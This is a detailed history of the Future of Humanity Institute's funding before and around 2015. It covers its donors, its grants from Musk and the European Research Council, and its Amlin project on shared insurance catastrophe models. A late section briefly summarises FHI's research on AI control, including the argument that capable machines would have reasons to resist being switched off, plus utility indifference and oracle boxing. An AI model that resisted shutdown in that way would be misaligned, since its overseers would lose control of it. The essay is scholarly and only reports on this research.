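Private donors gave FHI between £760,000 and £985,000 before 2016, not counting the large grants of 2015. Only one of them, Alexander Tamas, can be identified as a technology investor. FHI kept most of its donors' names private, and when it did publish a name, it usually left out the amount or the purpose. Blank cells in the table mark details that neither FHI nor the donor is known to have published.

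| Donor | Date | Amount | Purpose | Source of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed philanthropist | 2008–09 | £161,308 | | |
| Bright Horizons Foundation | 2008–09 | £46,072 | | |
| Two more unnamed philanthropists | 2008–09 | £13,435 and £9,392 | | |
| Other small gifts | 2008–09 | £780 in all | | |
| About ten private individuals | 2008–10 | | | |
| Unnamed donor to FutureTech | 2011 or later | £225,000 | Supplement to the School's grant | |
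| Alexander Tamas | To summer 2015 | | Daniel Dewey's fellowship | Technology investment |
| Investling Group | By October 2014 | | | |

Adding up the amounts in these rows would probably count some gifts twice. The ten gifts of 2008 to 2010 must include some of those from 2008–09, and Tamas may have been the unnamed donor to FutureTech.

The record is thin partly because FHI did little to seek private donations. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead in 2014 that the institute welcomed gifts from individuals but didn't spend much time asking for them.

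### Early and small donors

One donor, whom FHI did not name, gave £161,308 in 2008–09, or 70% of the £230,987 the institute received in donations that year. The gift is not a round sum in pounds, but it would equal $250,000 at an exchange rate of $1.55, which occurred in November 2008 and again the following May, so the donor may have been American. This is weak evidence, because the exchange rate varied so much that year that almost any sum in pounds would have matched a round number of dollars at some point. An American donor could also have made the money in property or banking just as easily as in software.

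The Bright Horizons Foundation is also hard to identify. A children's charity has a similar name, but it has no known connection with FHI, and funding research on human extinction would have been unusual for it. Sandberg describes his £760,000 figure as money from private individuals, so it may not include this foundation's gift. Adding the gift would raise FHI's total income by only about 1%.

According to Timelines Wiki, FHI reported "about 10" donations from private individuals for 2008 to 2010. The compiler adds that these gifts helped pay for work on catastrophic risks, AI safety and the ethics of technology. This is weak evidence of what the donors wanted, because FHI did not hire anyone specifically to work on AI safety until 2011, and the compiler may have been summarising the institute's later interests.

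The Investling Group is the last of the small donors known by name. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Thanks* (2014), posted on 1 October, is a single sentence thanking the group for a "recent financial contribution". Five days earlier, Dewey had appealed for donations to FHI on LessWrong. The group may have been responding to his post, or it may have agreed to the gift months before. Its name suggests an investment business but does not show whether its money came from technology.

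Small gifts could still be useful because FHI found some things hard to pay for out of institutional grants. Ó hÉigeartaigh gave Beckstead the example of prizes of a few thousand pounds each for students who wrote dissertation abstracts on topics that interested FHI. The institute had also flown in a journalist, Ross Andersen, whose visit led to coverage in the *Atlantic* and elsewhere. Ó hÉigeartaigh didn't say who paid for these, but flexible donations are the most likely source. If so, individuals did more to publicise FHI and attract young researchers than their share of its income suggests.

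### Alexander Tamas

Tamas, a technology investor, is the only private donor to FHI in this period whose name, purpose and source of wealth are all known. He was a partner at DST Global, an investment firm that bought a stake in Facebook in 2009, and later founded his own technology investment firm, Vy Capital.

In April 2014 Ó hÉigeartaigh said that Tamas's gift would pay for Dewey's fellowship until summer 2015, but he did not give the amount. Sandberg dates Dewey's appointment to 2012, so if Tamas paid from the start, the gift covered about three years. FHI estimated that a researcher cost £55,000 to £77,000 a year, which would put the total at £165,000 to £231,000.

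The unnamed donor's £225,000 for FutureTech falls near the top of this range. Spread over three years, it is £75,000 a year, which also fits the £90,000 or so that FHI seems to have received from private donors in 2013–14. The other £15,000 could plausibly be the "number of small donations" that Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned. FutureTech's interest in machine superintelligence would also have made it a natural recipient of the gift.

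None of this proves that Tamas was the FutureTech donor. Anyone who agreed to pay for one researcher for three years would have given a similar sum. Sandberg names Tamas elsewhere in his history but leaves the FutureTech donor anonymous, which is a little strange if they were the same person, although Martin is the only individual he names in that footnote. Ó hÉigeartaigh also listed Tamas's gift separately from the two large projects, one of which was very probably FutureTech, but he may only have been separating philanthropy from institutional grants, whichever programme received the money. On balance it is a reasonable guess that Tamas's gift and the FutureTech gift were the same. If they were not, FHI had another large private donor, whom nobody has named, in the years when it turned to AI.

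Sandberg also mentions an Alexander Tamas Initiative on Artificial Intelligence Safety, without giving a date or an amount. He says that two projects he dates to 2016, the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, followed and complemented it. The initiative was therefore probably under way by 2015. It may have been just a formal name for Dewey's fellowship, or Tamas may have given further money for AI research.

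Sandberg's totals limit how much more Tamas could have given. If he was not among the donors of 2008–09, his gifts before 2016 came to at most about £530,000, which is the £760,000 private total less the £230,987 given that year. The limit rises to about £750,000 if the £225,000 was separate from the £760,000. He probably gave much less, because FHI had other donors after 2009.

Counting only the estimated value of the fellowship, Tamas gave between 17% and 30% of FHI's private donations and between 4% and 6% of the income that Sandberg lists. The unnamed philanthropist of 2008–09 is the uncertainty that could most raise the technology investors' share. If that person also made a fortune in technology, their share of FHI's income would rise to between 7% and 9%.

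### Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel

Two better-known investors, Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, also gave money to groups concerned with AI risk in these years. There is no good evidence that either supported FHI before 2015.

The evidence that Tallinn donated to FHI comes from Fortune (2020), which called him "a prominent donor" but gave no dates or amounts in that passage. It also listed Musk, whose documented money did not arrive until 2015, so its list of funders can't be assumed to describe the early years. Tallinn was certainly not a large donor in 2013–14, when Tamas was the only one. He could have made a small gift that year, or a larger one earlier without FHI naming him.

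Tallinn's documented gift from this period was £60,000 to start Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which he founded with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. According to Beckstead, the money paid for workshops, travel, a website, some administrative help and part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time.

FHI received none of Tallinn's £60,000, but the gift still affected the institute because Ó hÉigeartaigh was its manager. In April 2014 he was moving from spending 30% of his time on the Cambridge centre to 80%, with the remaining 20% for FHI. The gift may have saved FHI part of his salary, but it also helped draw him away when FHI thought it had too few managers.

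Neither Sandberg nor Ó hÉigeartaigh names Thiel as a donor to FHI. He had been the main donor to the Singularity Institute, which was close to FHI and whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had spoken at FHI's 2008 conference on catastrophic risks, but this does not show that Thiel also funded FHI. He could have been one of the anonymous philanthropists, as could any rich person interested in the long-term future.

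### The Future of Life Institute's grants

FHI began to receive technology money on a much larger scale in July 2015, through the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had helped found. That January, the American institute had published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI safe and useful. Its signatories included the founders of DeepMind and leading AI researchers at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Musk responded by pledging $10 million for such research. Open Philanthropy, then called the Open Philanthropy Project, added $1,186,000.

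In the first round, nearly 300 applicants competed for about $7 million, and 37 teams won. FHI did very well, but published figures for its winnings vary:

- The University of Oxford announced a grant of £1 million, which FHI was to share with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.
- The Future of Life Institute listed $1.5 million under Bostrom's name.
- Sandberg gives $1.8 million as the amount that FHI's researchers received.

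The £1 million and the $1.5 million are the same grant. At the exchange rate of the time, about $1.56 to the pound, $1.5 million was worth £960,000, which the university rounded up in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) describes the $1.5 million project as a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk used the same description of the joint centre's purpose when it announced the £1 million.

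Sandberg's larger figure includes two smaller awards. The Oxford Martin School reported at the time that Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI had also won grants. Kumar's *AI Researcher Owain Evans* and *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* give the amounts.

| Recipient | Project | Dollars | Pounds, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Research centre on AI policy, shared with Cambridge | $1,500,000 | £960,000 |
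| Owain Evans | Teaching AI systems what people value by observing their choices | $227,212 | £146,000 |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Deciding which AI safety projects to fund | $119,670 | £77,000 |
| Total | | $1,846,882 | £1.18m |

The awards that FHI's researchers won add up to Sandberg's figure of $1.8 million, after rounding. FHI itself could spend less than that, because part of the largest grant was for Cambridge. Some of Cotton-Barratt's award may have gone elsewhere too, since he was also director of research at the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity.

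If all of the £1.18 million went to FHI, it was between 1.2 and 1.6 times as much as private donors had given the institute in the previous ten years. That comparison could reverse depending on how Oxford and Cambridge divided the centre's grant. If Cambridge received a quarter of it, FHI's awards came to about £940,000. If Cambridge received half, they came to about £700,000, slightly less than the lower estimate of all the earlier gifts.

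The change is much clearer in annual income. The earlier donations averaged between £76,000 and £99,000 a year over the decade, while the Future of Life Institute meant its grants to last up to three years. Even if Cambridge took half of the largest grant, FHI would have received more than £230,000 a year over three years, at least twice the earlier average. With the full grant, it would have received nearly £400,000 a year.

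Most of the £1.18 million awarded to FHI came from Musk. If the $7 million first round included all of Open Philanthropy's contribution, Musk supplied about 83% of the round, and a proportionate share of FHI's awards would be roughly £980,000. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Nearly all of FHI's awards can therefore be called technology-investor money, although neither Musk nor Moskovitz gave it to FHI directly.

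Musk also had closer ties to AI than Martin did. He helped found OpenAI in December 2015, five months after the awards. His funding gives more support to the suspicion that the technology industry paid for warnings about AI than anything earlier in FHI's history.

The case is weaker for the research that made FHI's name, because that research came first. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and Musk praised it publicly before he made his pledge. When it announced the grant, the University of Oxford linked FHI's expansion to the book's success and to endorsements from Musk and Bill Gates. Sandberg also says that the institute's funding rose substantially after the book succeeded. The university and FHI both had an interest in giving this account, but the dates support it.

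Most of the projects were to begin by September 2015, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The papers that Kumar lists as results of Bostrom's grant date from April 2016. They include Bostrom's study of openness in AI development and a paper by Armstrong and others on AI systems that people can safely interrupt. Armstrong had been at FHI since 2011, so the grant supported some established researchers as well as new ones.

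The School's funding for the project that paid Bostrom's salary was due to end in August 2015, and in April 2014 Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that FHI had yet to find a replacement. Musk's money began to arrive in September 2015.

FHI was also connected to the people running the competition through Dewey. Open Philanthropy reported that he was "highly involved" in helping the Future of Life Institute administer it in the first half of 2015. Tamas's gift was due to support Dewey's fellowship until that summer, so he was probably still an FHI fellow when colleagues were applying for the money. He later joined Open Philanthropy to manage its grants on the risks of advanced AI.

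Dewey's role in administering the competition deserves attention because Bostrom's centre won the programme's largest grant. But administering the competition did not necessarily mean choosing the winners, and according to the University of Oxford the applications went through a thorough academic review. Teams at Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon also won grants. Dewey's role is better evidence of how small the field was than of any favour to FHI, which was an obvious candidate for a grant on the long-term dangers of AI because very few other university groups had worked on the subject.

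### The European Research Council's grant

Two months later, on 1 September 2015, FHI announced a larger award from public funds. The European Research Council, which the European Union finances, had awarded Bostrom an Advanced Grant of €2 million, worth about £1.46 million.

Sources differ on how far this grant was for AI research. Timelines Wiki describes it as money for work on AI safety and existential risk. Sandberg says the project was about uncertainty and precaution, specifically how to make decisions when nobody can say how likely the outcomes are. His account is safer to rely on because he worked at FHI and describes the project more precisely. Such research applies to AI, but also to biotechnology and other new technologies with unknown dangers.

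The European grant made up 55% of the total value of the 2015 awards, and about two-thirds of FHI's share if half of the joint centre's money went to Cambridge. Technology investors therefore supplied a minority of the new money even in the year when Musk's reached the institute, though they supplied most of the money specifically for AI. Because of the European grant, FHI would probably not have closed if the Future of Life Institute had rejected its application, but it would have had much less to spend on AI policy.

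When Open Philanthropy made the first of its large grants to FHI in 2017, it listed the institute's other current funders as the Future of Life Institute, the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust and "several individual donors", whom it did not name.

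## The Amlin partnership on risk models

Amlin, a London insurer and reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), was FHI's second-largest funder before 2015, after the Oxford Martin School. It paid for research on a problem in its own business. Insurers estimate the cost of hurricanes, earthquakes and floods with computer models, and many license those models from the same few firms. Amlin worried that a mistake in one popular model could hit much of the market at once, as shared models of mortgage risk had hit the banks in 2008.

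### One error, many insurers

An insurer can price car insurance from its own claims, because it sees thousands of them a year. Large disasters are too rare for that, so it uses a catastrophe model. The insurer enters the address and value of each property. The model then simulates many possible storms or earthquakes, calculates the damage from each, and estimates the average annual loss and the odds of much larger losses. Insurers use the results to set prices and to decide how much capital to hold.

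The Oxford researchers Heinrich and Farmer count only three important providers of such models: RMS, EQECAT and AIR. In *Blind Faith*, Leonard (2015) quotes a Lloyd's underwriter who complained in 2007 that buyers and sellers in one part of the market sometimes relied on a single model with an 80% share. For a Category 5 hurricane hitting Houston, the underwriter's own model gave a loss of $93 billion, while one of the largest commercial models gave $42 billion.

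Suppose ten insurers each have a 5% chance of using a badly wrong model in a given year. If each has its own model and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong together is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten use the same model, the chance is 5%.

Each insurer has the same 5% chance of having a bad model in a given year, whether the models are shared or independent, so a regulator inspecting the insurers one at a time would see no difference. With independent models, at least one of the ten insurers will have a bad model in about 40% of years, against 5% with a shared one. But when a single insurer fails, the other nine can take on its customers, which can't happen if all ten fail together. Dividing the ten among three independent models would cut the chance that all are wrong to one in 8,000. In about 14% of years, though, at least one model would be wrong,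 affecting the three or four insurers using it.

This is an example of systemic risk, which comes from how the parts of a system interact rather than from a fault in any one part. Real catastrophe models are also less independent than those in the example, because different vendors fit them to the same historical data. Official views can make them more alike. J.B. Crozet, Amlin's head of underwriting modelling, told Leonard that a vendor who disagreed with the US Geological Survey about American earthquakes would struggle to sell a model.

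The 2011 floods in Thailand show how much insurers can lose when their models share an omission. Factories there made about a quarter of the world's hard drives, and when supplies stopped, their customers, many of them Japanese, claimed for lost business. The widely used models left out this kind of claim. Lloyd's alone put its liability at £1.4 billion.

### How Amlin came to FHI

FHI had contacts in insurance long before 2013. Peter Taylor, one of its research associates, had spent 25 years in the Lloyd's market and had managed loss-modelling departments, according to the speakers' biographies for FHI's 2008 *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*. In his talk there, *Insurance and Catastrophes*, Taylor explained where catastrophe models worked well and why they were likely to fall short on newer dangers such as biotechnology.

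Sandberg says Taylor started the Lighthill Risk Network, in conjunction with FHI's programme on catastrophic risk, to bring scientists' knowledge of risk to insurers and other financial firms. Wilson and Taylor, who helped run the network, say an advisory board led by the geologist Lord Oxburgh chose themes and looked for leading researchers. The network was still publishing reports on disaster scenarios in March 2020.

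Taylor may have introduced Amlin to FHI, but Sandberg says only that the company brought the problem to the institute. FHI was a reasonable choice, because Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg had argued in a 2010 paper that when an analysis gives a disaster a very small probability, such as one in a billion, the chance that the analysis is wrong may be far greater and may matter more. Reinsurers have this difficulty with their rarest and most expensive events.

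The partners announced the collaboration on 30 May 2013. According to the Oxford Martin School's *FHI & Amlin join forces to understand systemic risk* (2013), the project would last three years and pay for three full-time researchers and a project leader, under Bostrom's direction. Amlin's £0.9 million works out at £75,000 a year for each of the four posts, near the top of FHI's range for the cost of a researcher.

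The project had three public events:

- On 11 February 2014 the researchers presented their first findings at a conference in Oxford.
- In November 2014 Amlin held a briefing in London. Sandberg and Crozet debated the use of models with Andrew Coburn of RMS, one of the three main vendors, and the audience included people who later volunteered to help write a white paper.
- On 4 November 2015 Amlin and FHI published the white paper.

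Accounts differ on when the work began. At the white paper's launch, the School said the partners had been working together since the start of 2014. But Beckstead, Armstrong and Sandberg had already written a paper for the project in 2013, *Biased error search as a risk of modelling in insurance*, and a three-year agreement due to end in April 2016 would have started in spring 2013. The 2014 date probably refers to the public launch in Oxford.

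### Where the risk comes from

*Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, the white paper by the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party, traces the risk to the models, the organisations that use them, and human behaviour.

Some of the problems come from the data. When a building's construction is unknown, a model may use the average for the area. If every insurer fills the gap this way, they will all misjudge the same buildings. Vendors also build models where insurers already do most of their business, so less common risks tend to have the worst models, and underwriters (the people who decide which risks to accept and at what price) have little experience to help them correct those models.

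Competition and regulation push companies towards the same models. An underwriter who prices a rare disaster too cheaply wins business at once and may not see a claim for decades, so there is little to stop insurers from undercutting each other. European rules let an insurer calculate its own capital requirement, but only with a model that the regulator has approved and that the company uses in its decisions. A familiar model is easier to get approved and safer for the manager who picks it, since few people lose their jobs for making the same choice as everyone else.

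The behavioural part of the argument is closest to FHI's earlier interests. The working party describes an "autopilot" problem, in which people who supervise an automatic system lose the skills they would need if it failed. Its main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after a technical fault disengaged the autopilot and left the crew to work out what had happened. Younger underwriters may never have developed the judgement that colleagues who learned the trade before catastrophe models can fall back on.

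Faster computers can make this worse, because an executive who used to receive a quarterly report with an actuary's comments on its weaknesses can now call up the same figures every day without the comments. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, the project's manager at FHI, suggested in *Amlin and Oxford Uni probe modelling risk*, an interview with an Australian trade publication, that underwriters could write down their own estimate before seeing the model's. The working party also recommended practising for model failure, as pilots practise manual landings.

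Biased error search, the subject of the 2013 paper, is less obvious. Suppose an underwriter expects a loss of £6 million and the model gives £10 million. He looks for a mistake and may well find one. If the model gives £6 million, he doesn't look, although it may contain just as many mistakes. After years of such corrections, the model's results match what its users expect, and they take this as a sign that it is accurate. Sandberg gave Leonard an example from 1999, when the German weather service failed to give enough warning of the storm Lothar, partly because its system had rejected extreme readings as faulty.

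These mechanisms are plausible, but most of the white paper's evidence for them comes from aviation, banking and laboratory psychology. It does not establish how strongly they operate among insurers.

### The scorecard

The working party turned its analysis into a self-assessment scorecard for companies. A company rates ten factors from 0 (best) to 5 (worst), multiplies each rating by a weight, adds up the results and divides by five. The weights sum to 100, so the final score runs from 0 (least systemic risk) to 100 (most).

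| Factor | Weight | What the company measures | Rated 0 | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | 7 | Share of data from reliable, first-hand sources | 100% | 0% |
| Data granularity | 9 | Share of data without the level of detail the model expects | 0% | 100% |
| Model diversity | 14 | How evenly results draw on different models or parts of a model | Evenly | All from one |
| Model shopping | 9 | Share of model choices made on scientific merit and fitness for purpose | 100% | 0% |
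| Model market | 11 | Share of models with fewer than three suppliers or methods to choose from | 0% | 100% |
| Autopilot process | 10 | Share of key figures produced too often for anyone to review | 0% | 100% |
| Asymmetric error checking | 7 | Chance that someone carefully checks a decision that looks normal | 10% or more | Under 0.1% |
| Control of modelling process | 5 | Share of modelling under documented controls | 100% | 0% |
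| Risk diversification | 14 | How evenly the company spreads its business over different risks | Evenly | All in one |
| Market competition | 14 | Share of business in markets where prices can fall over 30% below the technically justified level | 0% | 100% |

For the two factors about evenness, the company calculates a normalised entropy, which is 1 when every part contributes equally and 0 when one part contributes everything. For three models with shares x₁, x₂ and x₃, the formula is −(x₁ ln x₁ + x₂ ln x₂ + x₃ ln x₃) / ln 3. In the white paper's invented example, a company relies on one model five times as heavily as on each of two others. The shares are about 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14, which gives an entropy of 0.72 and a rating of 3.

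That company's score improves from 61.6 in the first year to 57.8 in the second, mainly because new suppliers enter a market that had only one, which lowers the score by 4.4 points. But the company also concentrates its business on fewer kinds of risk, which raises the score by 2.8.

The scorecard has a weakness relevant to Amlin's original question. It measures the variety of models within a company, although the danger comes from different companies relying on the same models. A company that gives equal weight to the three main vendors' models gets a perfect rating for model diversity. It can also get a perfect rating for model market, because three suppliers are enough to count as an unrestricted choice. If all ten insurers in the earlier example did this, each would have a more reliable estimate, but they would all have the same one.

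The same difficulty affects risk diversification. Elsewhere in the white paper, the working party cites research by Robert May and colleagues on the 2008 crisis. Each bank had made itself safer by spreading its investments, but because the banks spread them in similar ways, they became more likely to fail together. The scorecard still rewards a company for spreading its own risks. The working party accepts that the scorecard is "local", but argues that habits which endanger one company tend to endanger the market too. That is probably true of careless checking, but less so of diversification.

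They also advised against using the scores to compare or regulate companies, because companies would learn to improve their scores without reducing the risk. Amlin's chief underwriting officer, Simon Beale, was less careful in his foreword to the same document, where he described the scorecard as something that "firms and regulators" could use to monitor and manage risk.

### Experiments and simulations

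The weights came from a pilot experiment with underwriters, a computer simulation of the insurance market that FHI had built, and a Delphi exercise. In a Delphi exercise, experts answer a questionnaire, see the spread of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers.

The company, by then renamed MS Amlin, later described the experiment. Underwriters received the kind of information a broker would normally send them and estimated the expected losses, sometimes with the model's output or the market price and sometimes without. The researchers gave them either five minutes or an hour for a scenario, to compare quick judgements with careful ones. They repeated some scenarios to see whether an underwriter would give the same answer twice, and compared underwriters' answers to see how far they agreed.

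The underwriters relied on the models less than the researchers had feared. They also tended to ignore market prices. When they had enough other evidence, they mostly avoided anchoring on the model's figure (starting from it and adjusting too little).

This fits badly with Amlin's publicity. When the white paper came out, Amlin (2015) announced that decision-makers in insurance were over-reliant on "autopilot" and trusted models too much. The only experiment on working underwriters gave little support for that claim, though it did not refute it. MS Amlin's account doesn't give the number of participants or the size of any effect, and people who know that researchers are testing their judgement may use it more than they do on an ordinary working day. The company was also reporting on "our underwriters" and had an interest in a flattering result.

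According to the white paper, FHI's simulation instead suggested that systemic risk falls when firms use different models, as one would expect from the simple arithmetic of the ten insurers. The main text gives no figures for the size of the reduction.

*The underwriter and the models* (Armstrong, Weick and colleagues, 2017) also used records of real decisions. It examined catastrophe policies that a major reinsurer had written since 2006 to see how closely its underwriters followed the models and when they departed from them. This was a better way to study everyday behaviour than an experiment, and FHI could hardly have done it without a company willing to share its records.

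### Who wrote it and what Amlin gained

The working party had thirty named members, all volunteers. Eleven worked for general insurers, including three for Amlin. Five worked for companies that sell models, including RMS and AIR, and four were brokers. One each came from the Bank of England, the rating agency Standard & Poor's, the consultancy PwC and the life insurer Prudential. The members took part under a confidentiality rule, and their employers did not endorse the result.

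The other six came from Oxford: Sandberg, Snyder-Beattie, Owain Evans, Ben Levinstein, Cecilia Tilli and Feng Zhou. Robohub's *Anders Sandberg* calls Sandberg the project's senior researcher, and Snyder-Beattie managed it in its early stages. Nick Beckstead and Stuart Armstrong wrote some of the project's other papers but were not members of the working party. Neither FHI nor Amlin seems to have published a list of which salaries the contract paid.

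Sandberg may have received money from a second insurance company. A biographical note beside his article *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2015) mentions an AXA Research Fellowship, funded by the French insurer AXA. The note gives no dates or amount, and his later list of FHI's income leaves out the fellowship. The School may have updated the note after 2015.

Neither the Amlin agreement nor a summary of who could approve or delay the results is public. The closest thing to published terms is a statement Beale made for the Oxford conference, reposted in *Amlin and Oxford University launch major research project into the Systemic Risk* (ykkactuarial, 2014). Beale said that Amlin was funding "public research" and also "taking an active role", with insurance practitioners testing the academics' ideas. Amlin said it had "commissioned" the work.

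Amlin also published much of the research. Oxford's record of the white paper, *Systemic risk of modelling in insurance* (2015), lists MS Amlin as the publisher, as does the University of Kent's record of the 2017 study. The Oxford record also marks the white paper as peer reviewed but does not name the reviewers. None of this shows that Amlin changed or withheld any findings, but a company has more opportunity to do so when it publishes the research it paid for than when a journal does.

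In return for its money, Amlin got research on its own underwriters and a good deal of favourable attention. Its press release quoted the president of the Reinsurance Association of America praising Amlin's "thought leadership", and the company later ran a series of articles about the project on its website.

Amlin may also have hoped for lighter regulation. The white paper recommended that regulators tolerate more variety in companies' estimates of risk, and Crozet complained to Leonard about the burden the rules placed on insurers. An insurer with its own modelling team would benefit from more freedom to depart from the standard models. But the recommendation also follows from the argument about shared errors, so it would be unfair to attribute it to Amlin's interests alone.

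### AI in the project's outputs

The white paper contains nothing about the dangers of advanced AI. The subject comes up only in passing, mostly as a source of comparisons:

- Teams of humans and computers had beaten the best chess program by 53 to 42 in a 2014 tournament, which the authors took as evidence that human judgement still adds something.
- Machine-learning researchers had found that combining several models usually gives better predictions than relying on one.
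- A neural network could have calculated the scorecard, but the authors preferred a simple weighted sum because users can see what produced the result.

The authors also quote Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, but the passage is about human biases. FHI's own article for the public, *Why systemic risk in catastrophe modelling is crucially important*, mentions pandemics and nuclear war as dangers that insurers might one day have to consider, but not AI.

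AI risk does appear in the publicity. MS Amlin's *Computer models* opens with Elon Musk's remark that AI is probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", before turning to Sandberg and insurance. The article came out after the white paper, and its writer seems to have used Musk to catch the reader's attention. Another article in the series compares the autopilot problem with driverless cars and medical algorithms. Over-reliance on machines is also a concern in AI safety, but the project's researchers were studying software that insurers already used, and the danger they described could arise from ordinary human complacency alone.

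Sandberg believes that this was the Oxford philosophy department's first collaboration with industry. In 2024, he judged it useful and indirectly linked to FHI's interests, but "not a natural fit". That seems right. The work drew on what FHI knew about bias, rare disasters and unreliable probabilities, but it also required detailed knowledge of insurance, and according to MS Amlin, Sandberg knew nothing about the industry when he began.

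FHI later handed the research over to a collaboration with the Institute for New Economic Thinking, another group in the Oxford Martin School, which had more experience of modelling markets. The collaboration produced *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019), which models insurers and reinsurers with individual balance sheets to study what happens when they share risk models. The paper concludes that regulators should encourage insurers to use a wider range of models.

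## Which money paid for the work on AI

Amlin's money helped pay for staff who supported FHI's AI researchers, although Amlin did not commission any research on AI. Meanwhile, Bostrom directed Amlin's insurance project on a salary that very probably came from the Oxford Martin School. Because of such overlaps, finding out who paid each person who worked on AI is a better guide to a funder's contribution to that work than its share of FHI's income.

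### FHI's work on AI before 2015

FHI's most influential work on AI was Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which he began in 2009. It argues that machines much more intelligent than people could become very powerful, that controlling them looks difficult, and that people would probably get only one chance to do it.

Much of the argument rests on two ideas from Nick Bostrom's 2012 paper *The superintelligent will*. The orthogonality thesis is that a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so a very capable machine need not have decent aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is that machines with very different goals would have reasons to take similar steps. For example, a machine built to run a factory and one built to prove theorems would both do better if they had more computers and nobody switched them off. Either could come into conflict with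 people, even if nobody designed it to harm them.

The University of Oxford's *AI* (2021), a case study for the national assessment of research, credits the book with bringing together the arguments about the risk and reports sales of more than 250,000 copies.

FHI's other main publications and talks on AI risk were narrower:

- *Utility indifference* (2010), a technical report by Armstrong, was about designing an AI that does not care whether some event happens. Such a machine would have no reason to stop people from switching it off.
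- *Machine intelligence survey* (2011), by Sandberg and Bostrom, reported when people at an FHI conference expected human-level AI.
- Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, examined whether people could safely use and control an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions.
- *General purpose intelligence* (2013), by Armstrong, defended the orthogonality thesis.
- *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Vincent Müller, was a short introduction to the dangers.
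- Armstrong, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kaj Sotala published a paper in 2014 on how unreliable predictions about AI have been.
- Dewey (2014), in *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, described how an AI that kept improving itself could cause a catastrophe by accident, and compared possible responses.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the largest survey, a questionnaire sent to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 that received 170 answers. Half of the respondents gave machines at least an even chance of doing most human jobs as well as a typical person by 2040. On average, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at 31%.

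FHI also hosted four conferences on AI between 2011 and 2013. At the Winter Intelligence Conference in January 2011, Bostrom's colleagues circulated an early manuscript of his book. About 85 people seem to have attended, since 35 people answered a survey there, a response rate of 41%. In December 2012 FHI hosted a conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), then held its own conference on the risks. The two drew 111 participants.

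The Philosophy and Theory of AI conference took place in Oxford in September 2013. Its organisers accepted 34 papers, about a third of those submitted. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and a leading figure in AI, gave the keynote address and later became active in work on AI risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead in 2014 that Russell had become active in this work because of FHI's efforts to raise awareness.

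The institute also hosted workshops with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. Timelines Wiki lists a week-long mathematics workshop in November 2013 and another workshop in July 2014.

### Tracing the salaries

FHI's acknowledgements do little to identify its funders. Armstrong and colleagues thank thirteen people in their paper on oracles but mention no funder. Bostrom thanks his "funders, friends, and family" without naming the funders. He names James Martin, Tamas, Tallinn and Musk as people with whom he had discussed the subject, which does not show that any of them gave money.

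Job titles are more useful. In January 2015, the Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* called Dewey the "Alexander Tamas Research Fellow" at FutureTech. A biographical note for Russell, Dewey and Tegmark gives a longer title ending "on Machine Superintelligence and the Future of AI". Ó hÉigeartaigh also named Tamas as the donor, so there is little doubt that Tamas paid for Dewey's position.

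The School's version of the title also makes it more likely that Tamas was the unnamed donor who gave FutureTech £225,000, because it places his fellow, Dewey, in that programme. This isn't proof, because Russell and colleagues place Dewey at FHI, and people often used the two names interchangeably.

Bostrom's salary in 2014 came from the large project due to end in August 2015, which was very probably FutureTech. Before that, it most likely came from the founding grant. The University of Oxford dates Bostrom's employment from October 2012, although he had directed FHI since 2005, and Armstrong's from August 2015, although he arrived in 2011. These are probably the dates of new contracts. A new contract for Bostrom in October 2012 would fit the end of the founding grant that year.

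Müller's funding is also fairly easy to trace. Sandberg says Müller joined because of FutureTech, and credits him with much of the success of the AI conferences. In a notice for the 2013 conference, Müller (2013) listed both a James Martin research title and a professorship at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki, so the college presumably paid part of his income.

Armstrong's funding is harder to trace. Two pieces titled *Stuart Armstrong*, an author profile on The Conversation and Danaylov's (2014) introduction to a podcast interview, call him a James Martin Research Fellow. Timelines Wiki dates his arrival to September 2011, the month FutureTech began. This suggests that the School paid him. But in November 2012 FHI was paying him from unassigned funds, so either FutureTech did not cover his post or it had stopped doing so. His title may have meant only that he belonged to a School institute.

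Sandberg was paid from the same unassigned funds that month. FHI announced the Amlin agreement six months later, and both he and Armstrong wrote papers for the project in 2013. The Amlin money may therefore have been at least part of the grant they were waiting for. This is more likely for Sandberg, the project's senior researcher, than for Armstrong, who continued to publish mainly on AI.

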